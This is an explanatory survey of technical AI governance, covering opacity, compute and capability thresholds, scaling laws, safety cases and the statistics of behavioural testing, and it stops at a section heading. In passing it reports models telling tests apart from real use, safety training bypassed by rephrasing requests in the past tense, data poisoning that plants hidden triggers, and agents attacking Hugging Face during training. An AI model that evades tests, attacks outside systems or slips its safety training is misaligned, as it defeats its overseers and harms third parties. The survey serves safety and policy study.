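# Technical means of governing AI systems that are hard to inspect

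## Technical governance, opacity and unpredictability

Technical AI governance is the use of technical analysis and tools to help people make and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). A law may require a company to test a model for dangerous skills before release, or to report very large training runs to a government. Someone then has to design the test or measure the computation used in training, and someone has to check the result. The field deals mostly with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Much of the concern is about frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability available at the time.

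Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) map the field in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. By "technical" they mean work in the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and by "governance" the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Research that makes a model safer or more reliable counts only if it also helps someone govern. For instance, engineers who track progress in AI video can warn a government that convincing fake footage is coming. Better estimates of harm help lawmakers choose between requiring registration and requiring disclosure, and a reliable way of testing a model from outside helps an auditor enforce a safety rule. But policy can get ahead of the tools it needs. Policymakers in Europe and the United States took up watermarking (hidden signals in AI-made content that a detector can pick up)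 while it was still unclear whether the existing methods would do what they wanted.

### A map of the field

Reuel and colleagues arrange the field as a grid. One axis lists six capacities that a governor needs.

| Capacity | What it means | One open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating a system's capabilities, risks and effects on society | Knowing whether a test has found most of a system's weaknesses |
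| Access | Interacting with a system, including its internals, and obtaining data about it | Opening a dataset to researchers without exposing the people in it |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system's development, behaviour or safety | Confirming where a chip is |
| Security | Protecting a system's components from theft, tampering and misuse | Building models that resist harmful modification |
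| Operationalization | Turning laws and principles into concrete procedures or standards | Translating a policy goal into a technical requirement |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development, use and effects change | Mapping the supply chain |

The other axis lists four targets: data, compute (the computing work and hardware behind a model), models and algorithms, and deployment, meaning the use of a system in the real world. Assessment, access, verification and security are each paired with every target, which makes sixteen cells. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring each cover all four targets together. Reuel and colleagues do not claim that their capacities never overlap or that the list is complete.

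Verifying what data a model was trained on is difficult. A developer may give a regulator a model and a clean dataset, and claim to have trained the model on that dataset, when it actually used something else. Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol in 2023 by which a developer could prove the link, and Reuel and colleagues list its limits. A dishonest developer could still include a small amount of harmful data, enough to plant a hidden trigger in the model. The protocol does not work when some of the data is generated only during training. It also requires the developer to hand over the data, the model and the code, which companies guard. An auditor can instead query the model and try to infer from its answers whether it was trained on a particular document, but these methods are not yet robust.

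Reuel and colleagues warn against techno-solutionism, the habit of answering social and often moral questions with technical fixes alone, and they describe many of the tools in their catalogue as hypothetical. Some of the aims conflict, since broad access to a system can make it harder to secure. Some of the tools could also be misused. For example, a mechanism in a chip that reveals large training runs could help someone spy on people who use such chips lawfully. Even solving every technical problem in the grid would not settle how much surveillance is acceptable, or how much say the countries that AI affects should have in international rules.

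### How training produces a model

Much of the difficulty comes from how companies make these models. A conventional program consists of instructions that people wrote, whereas a modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected processing units ("neurons"). Each connection carries a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and the network produces nonsense.

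Training changes a model's weights step by step. For a language model, the training software gives the network a stretch of text and has it predict the next word. The software compares the prediction with the actual next word, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this across billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, write that this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further. They may give it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they don't want.

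Developers choose the training data, the network's architecture and the measure of error, but nobody writes a rule into the weights for what to do when a customer demands a refund or a teenager asks about poisons. Even the measure of error is a proxy, because predicting the next word only partly overlaps with giving accurate and helpful answers.

Inspectors therefore cannot read a model's weights the way they read program code. In a bank's payment software, an inspector can find the line that refuses a transfer when the balance is too low and ask the bank to change it. A model may behave as if it followed such a rule, but no line contains the rule. The model spreads information across many neurons, and most neurons seem to take part in many different functions.

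In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models with the vast majority of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had a few dozen connections instead of the usual thousands. They then chose simple tasks and pruned the model to the smallest set of connections that could still perform each one. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python with the same mark, single or double, that had opened it, a rule a programmer could write in a line or so. The researchers found a small circuit that detects a quotation mark, classifies it as single or double, ignores the text in between and copies the type to the end. The circuit still worked after they removed everything else, and the model failed at the task once they deleted the circuit's few connections.

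That explanation is about as complete as one could ask for, but it required a purpose-built model and a very easy task. For somewhat harder behaviour, such as tracking what type of data a variable holds, the researchers could offer only partial explanations. Large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted, and frontier models are much bigger.

### Secrecy and intrinsic opacity

Researchers worried about opaque algorithms well before the current generation of models. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell examined spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, and distinguished three sources of opacity. First, companies and states deliberately keep some systems secret. Second, many people lack the technical literacy to understand a system even when they can see it. Third, some opacity arises from machine learning itself, because of the algorithms' characteristics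 and the scale at which they work. A regulator can compel a company to disclose its system and hire people who can read the code, but neither step removes the third kind of opacity, because there is no existing explanation to disclose or read.

For frontier models, the important distinction is between opacity by secrecy, where the owner withholds information about how a system works from outsiders, and intrinsic opacity, where nobody, including the developer, can fully explain how the system produces its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues draw much the same distinction, and point out that policymakers would still face withheld information even if scientists closed the gaps in their understanding. Nor would disclosing the information close those gaps. OpenAI can examine every weight of its own models and every record of how it trained them, yet it writes, "We design the rules of training, but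 not the specific behaviors that emerge". An outside auditor with the same access would begin with the same limited understanding.

Secrecy is still a large problem. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added indicators and companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same companies all disclosed less. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and what happens once a model is in use.

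Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, including intellectual property and security. But transparency scores vary widely. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, IBM scored 95, while the lowest group of companies averaged around 15. This gap suggests that companies withhold a good deal by choice rather than necessity. Differences in customers may also partly explain it, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies that sell to other businesses disclose considerably more.

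Publishing a model's weights does not by itself make the model transparent. Stanford CRFM found that the five developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, outscored the eight that keep their weights closed on transparency, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, scored in the bottom half. Downloading a model does not reveal what data went into it if the developer keeps that secret, and the weights are no easier for outsiders to interpret than for the developer. Wider access lets more researchers study capable models, which may reduce intrinsic opacity over the years, but it gives little help to a regulator who has to decide this month.

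Rules go wrong when their drafters confuse what nobody can yet reliably explain about a model with what its developer knows but has not disclosed. A legislature that orders a company to explain why its model gave a certain answer may receive an explanation that is plausible but wrong, because current techniques for interpreting models rest on major simplifications and can mislead. A company can also exploit the confusion by claiming that AI is a black box when asked what data it used or what its own tests found, although its staff know both.

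### What is hard to foretell

Predictability is how well someone can anticipate a system's capabilities and its behaviour in new conditions from what is already known. It is related to opacity but distinct from it. Doctors have prescribed reliable drugs long before anyone knew why they worked, and meteorologists understand the physics of weather far better than they can forecast next month's rain.

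Bridges sometimes collapse, but engineers can assess them in several ways that are much less reliable for AI models. A bridge inspector has drawings, knows the strength of the steel, and can measure a crack and calculate how it affects the load the bridge can bear. Engineers can work out roughly what a new bridge will carry before anyone builds it. They can also expect traffic after an inspection to resemble traffic before it, and long records of wear and past failures help them estimate how often a part will fail.

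Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, because they train it towards a general objective, and particular skills emerge along the way. They can remain uncertain after training, even with full access to the model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A model that fails to show a skill in a test may lack the skill, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Reuel and colleagues therefore treat behavioural tests as giving only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm. A finished model can also improve after it has been tested, since developers now gain much of their progress from further training, extra computing at the time of use and tools they attach to the model.

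It is also uncertain how a model will behave in conditions unlike its tests. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as their more reliable counterparts on standard tests, so a buyer could not have detected the problem from the scores. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which complicates testing.

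Testers can try only a sample of the inputs a model might receive, so they can easily miss rare failures. Reuel and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words). There are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible strings of just 20 tokens, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Suppose a tester draws *n* requests at random from real use and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so ten thousand tests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. At one request each, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 210,000 failures a week. Even this calculation is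 optimistic, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use.

Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. More testing helps only partly. A tester who runs a million random requests instead of ten thousand can put a much tighter limit on the failure rate for that kind of request, but learns nothing more about how the model handles other kinds or what its successor will be able to do.

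### What to observe and what to predict

Any technical means of governing AI raises the questions of what the governor must observe and what it must predict. The governor may be a regulator, an auditor or a company's own safety staff. What it must observe often depends on which of these it is, since an auditor may see only a model's outputs while the staff can examine the model's weights.

Verifying what data a model was trained on is a separate problem from predicting how the model will behave. To run the protocol of Choi and colleagues, a regulator needs access to the data, the weights and the code. A company may want to keep these secret, but a law can require it to hand them over. The check then confirms or refutes a claim about past training. To decide whether the model is fit for release, a regulator must also predict what training on that data will lead the model to do. No law can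 compel a company to supply the knowledge this requires, because, as Reuel and colleagues note, researchers have only an incomplete understanding of how particular training samples contribute to problematic behaviour.

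## Thresholds that decide which systems face stricter rules

Regulators cannot give every AI model the same scrutiny, so they need a rule for choosing which to examine closely. Current rules use two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold covers any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. A capability threshold covers a model once tests suggest it can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended computer networks without help. Governments have mostly written compute thresholds into law, while AI companies have built capability thresholds into their own safety frameworks.

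### Counting operations

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers can estimate the total for a training run from the model's design, since training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can also multiply the number of chips by the operations each chip completes per second and the length of the run in seconds. Twenty thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days.

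The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and it classifies models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A provider can contest the classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model this way on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

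Companies often build on one another's models, which complicates counting training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the Commission's rule of thumb that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the Illinois law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cooley says the law takes effect on 1 January 2028, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the date as 1 January 2027. According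 to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because they can measure it without understanding the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that developers can estimate it before they build anything, and that data centre operators may be able to confirm it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that few companies make the necessary chips, and that large computing facilities can be detected and developers can be denied access to them. But regulators still rely on developers' self-reported figures, a weakness that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds in every regime it reviews.

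### Compute as a stand-in for capability

For years, the amount of compute used to train a model was a good indicator of what it could do, which made it useful to regulators. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used around 100 times the training compute of the one before and was plainly more capable.

GPT-5, released in 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that its final training run very likely used less compute. Had GPT-5 followed the earlier trend, the first stage of its training alone would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A threshold set between the amounts of compute used to train the two models would have applied stricter rules to GPT-4.5, even though it was the weaker model.

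Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, attributes the change to post-training, which follows the initial stage of training a model to predict text (pre-training). Developers used to use about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which Epoch AI roughly estimates cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold. In its illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once the company had learned to scale up the new methods.

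It also raises the question of whether a smaller model's compute total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training text. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the EU guidelines cover a related case. When a developer condenses a model into a smaller one, the compute behind the original counts toward the smaller model's total.

The move to reasoning models is one example of algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of its speed vary widely. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, while Bengio and colleagues report a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks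 (standard sets of test questions). It compared models within three families to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms. Its central estimate is a sixfold reduction a year, but the range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold, largely because results differed so much across the three families.

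Higher figures come from studying catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the models that used the least compute at each capability level between 2023 and 2025. It finds a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The paper forecasts about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, which would inflate these numbers. But catch-up is the rate that matters most for a threshold, because it determines how soon a developer below the threshold can match the models above it.

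If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years.

| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 15 months |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10²³ | About 9 months |

At the slowest rate, the European threshold would still cover the model after two years, but only barely. At the sixfold rate, it would miss the model by a wide margin. The American thresholds would not cover the model in any row.

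AI models do not become more efficient at a steady rate, so a threshold that a legislature lowers automatically each year may not match actual progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which modern language models use. The gains also depended on size. Very small models became only about eight times more efficient, while the estimated gain at much larger scales was about 3,360-fold.

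The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This wider coverage is a defect if lawmakers meant to supervise only the few most advanced systems, but not if they care about an absolute level of danger, because the later models will probably be more capable than the ones they had in mind.

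### Compute spent after training

Users can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute when they run it (inference), for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute thresholds and finds that they apply only to training compute, so none attaches any duty to inference compute.

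*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes counting both, with a weighted sum of logarithms:

capability score = *a* log(training compute) + *b* log(inference compute)

With equal weighting, a model with a tenth of the training compute would reach the same score if its user applied ten times as much compute to each task. The right weighting probably differs between tasks. A regulator would also have to know how much compute customers will use, which even the developer may not know at release. After someone publishes a model's weights, nobody can observe how much compute people use in total to run it.

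*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that training compute works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who may deserve more scrutiny. This seems right, because a developer with a very large training run almost certainly has a model worth examining, but a small training run is weak evidence that a model is harmless, and that evidence gets weaker every year.

### Thresholds on what a model can do

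Capability thresholds tie stricter rules directly to a model's potential for harm. A company first picks a kind of severe harm and describes how skilled a model would have to be to contribute to it. It then designs tests for that skill, runs them on each new model, and applies stronger safeguards if the results reach that level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, finds that the policies it compares also set conditions for halting development when safeguards fall short.

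OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it could do damage before release.

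Legal and corporate thresholds are now used together. Illinois uses compute and revenue to decide which developers must publish a safety framework, and the framework contains the capability levels. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a version of its framework that shows how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. This arrangement means legislators don't have to define dangerous capabilities in a statute, but it leaves the definitions largely to the companies.

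Capability thresholds are much harder to apply than compute thresholds. Someone has to choose the right test and draw out the model's full ability. Even then, a company may have to add safeguards just because it cannot rule a capability out, as several companies did in 2025.

### Leaving a margin between tests

A model can cross a threshold between one test and the next. To guard against this, a company can set its trigger below the level it considers dangerous, leaving a gap called a safety buffer. If a capability doubles every four months and the company tests every six months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. The company would then have to act when a test shows about 35 per cent of the dangerous level.

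If the company also needs three months to build safeguards, the buffer has to cover nine months of growth, a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. The trigger then drops to 21 per cent of the dangerous level, and many models that pose no such danger will set it off.

A doubling time of four months is realistic for at least one measure of capability. Ho and colleagues convert their capability scores into the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time, and find that this length doubles every four to five months. Nobody has shown that skill at designing pathogens or attacking networks grows at the same pace.

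Companies have also scheduled tests by compute instead of by date. OpenAI's early framework called for tests at least every time "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, doubled, according to the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, which is almost four doublings a year. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that one important ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that the risk could therefore change within a threefold increase or less.

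OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings show how little time a company may have between one risk threshold and the next. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, and it later released the model with restricted cyber abilities. The two decisions came about seven months apart, so a company that tested every six months might have run only one test between them. Because these are the dates of a cautious company's decisions, they show only roughly how fast the models' cyber skill grew.

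The safeguards were not all ready in time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and then extended its strictest monitoring to all uses of the model that involved tools. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold, as did a significant number of tasks that engineers were moving to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to the evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A larger buffer would have given OpenAI time to move those tasks without stopping them.

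### What scaling laws predict

To choose a buffer, a company has to forecast how a capability will grow. It can forecast one thing well. As developers add compute, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵅ

where *L* is the error, *C* is the training compute and *E* is the part of the text that no model could predict. Developers fit *A*, *E* and α to small training runs and read off the expected error for a large one.

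However, nobody regulates prediction error. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports its models' scores on log-perplexity, a measure of this error. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Over the same interval, the models went from fluent conversation to what Pachocki calls "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. He writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those scores.

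Researchers dispute how abrupt such gains are. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) described skills that seemed absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. For example, a task with a ten-token answer might give credit only if every token is correct. If a model's accuracy on each token improves steadily from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its score on the task goes from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Partial credit would show the progress much earlier.

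The measurement argument is persuasive for many benchmarks, but it is of limited help to a safety team. An attack on a computer network also succeeds only if every step works, so the danger can appear suddenly even when the component skills improve gradually. Testers who track those skills may get an early warning if they identify which ones matter before systems start completing the whole task.

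Forecasts of general ability are more accurate than forecasts of particular skills. Ho and colleagues find that the best models improved fairly steadily on the study's combined scale. Extending that trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated progress over the following year, though it would not have predicted the arrival of reasoning models. In tests on simulated data, their method usually detected a sudden doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration. A regulator could therefore use it to prompt an inquiry, but for little else.

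In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that the industry set shared thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. Perplexity improves on counting operations because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it leaves out the reasoning methods behind GPT-5, and Pachocki concedes that developers' scores are hard to compare, according to Mint's *Explained*. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity threshold would have registered almost none of the progress between them. Outsiders also cannot verify the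 scores, which come from OpenAI's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Arguing that a system is safe

A threshold marks the point at which a company should worry about a system, but it does not establish that the safeguards applied beyond that point are good enough. To show that they are, some developers and researchers have turned to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

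The developer starts with a claim, such as that a model will not be able to attack outside systems during a training run. It divides the claim into parts: the model has no internet access, monitors will catch any attempt to gain it, and staff will stop the run in time. Each part needs evidence, and a reviewer looks for the weakest part. In its sketches of such arguments, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. It aims instead for a checkable argument that ideally puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

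On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The requirement would move the decision earlier than pre-release testing, which comes too late if a model can cause harm while it is still in training, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

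The Chinese business journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

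The dissenting report is a sensible precaution, since the people who build a model have every reason to find their own argument convincing. But the reviewers with a veto are still OpenAI executives, who face much the same commercial pressure. The case also depends on a forecast, because the model will be more capable at the end of the run than at the beginning.

### When a company may decline to stop

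Better tests and arguments do not oblige a company to act on them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic could therefore measure a dangerous capability correctly, recognise that its safeguards were inadequate, and continue development because a rival was close behind.

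Companies still pause work voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. InfoCom reports that Anthropic later delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic said was unrelated to any security incident. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind others. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards and what role governments would have.

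## Testing a system by its behaviour

Capability thresholds and safety cases both depend on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In most evaluations the tester has black-box access, which means sending the model questions or tasks and reading its responses. This method has the great advantage of not requiring a theory of how the model works, which nobody has yet. But a regulator deciding on a release wants to know how the model will behave among millions of users, and the tester has only seen how it behaved in the test. Predicting behaviour after release from test results takes a series of inferences, each of which depends on an assumption that can fail.

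### From a risk to a score

The tester starts by choosing a risk, such as a model helping someone break into a company's network. That risk depends on the system's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (the resources and opportunities open to it), which Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful content, but users could trick it into doing so, so it had the capability without the propensity. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers on its own but succeed with a web browser, by finding an online calculator. A tester who withheld the browser would underestimate a product that includes one. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever a company proposes to expand a system's affordances.

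Next, the tester writes tasks that stand in for the real harm, assuming that a model's skill at the tasks reflects its ability to cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they claim to assess. Models can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question through a shortcut, which inflates their scores. Some dangerous skills are also hard to test directly, because testing them would involve dangerous work, such as certain steps in developing a weapon.

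The tester then has to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. This may take better instructions, more attempts, extra tools or a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks a skill unless the procedure would have revealed that skill. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends checking this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the skill. Kaur says companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testing procedure reveals the skill in them.

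The procedure also has to separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. The team would then be nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one. In Kaur's calculation, a tester would need roughly 4,400 fixed prompts to get equally strong evidence when the dangerous model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one half as often. But if the team would also beat 85 per cent of acceptable models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model, so its failure would be weak evidence that a model is acceptable. Readers therefore need to know how often a company's attacks succeed on acceptable models as well as on dangerous ones.

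Good elicitation takes time, and outside testers often get little of it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the non-profit SecureBio had four business days to assess the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before release. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

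Finally, someone has to score the results, and the choice of what to count matters more than it may appear. Kaur cites the documentation for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. That is about 1.2 per cent of prompts, but users receive individual responses, and the document does not give the number of harmful responses. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were bad.

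### What a clean run proves

Many safety tests end with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can look for the failure rate at which this would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run would be even less likely at any higher failure rate, so the tester can rule those rates out with 95 per cent confidence.

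For 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.0003, which allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The table follows Kaur's calculations for different failure rates. The 520 tests in the second column match the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests find nothing | Chance that 10,000 tests find nothing | Clean tests needed to rule it out |
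|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.01% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | Under 0.01% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 37% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90% | About 300,000 |

Testing works well for common faults but less well for rare ones. If a model fails either once in 100 requests or once in 200, a run of 520 tests with no failures is almost 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the choice is between once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the same run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

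Kaur also works out how much evidence a cautious regulator would need. Suppose the regulator starts out thinking that two failure rates are equally likely, one twice the other, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the higher rate is one in 100, the regulator needs 915 tests without a failure. If it is one in 10,000, the regulator needs about 92,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examines has 2,100 questions.

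*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that testing each layer of protection separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system as a black box when nothing is assumed about how the layers' failures depend on each other. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 requests and a monitor misses one bad output in 1,000. Multiplying these rates suggests that one bad output gets through per million requests, but this assumes that the failures are independent, and the same unusual request may defeat both layers.

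### Why the tests must resemble use

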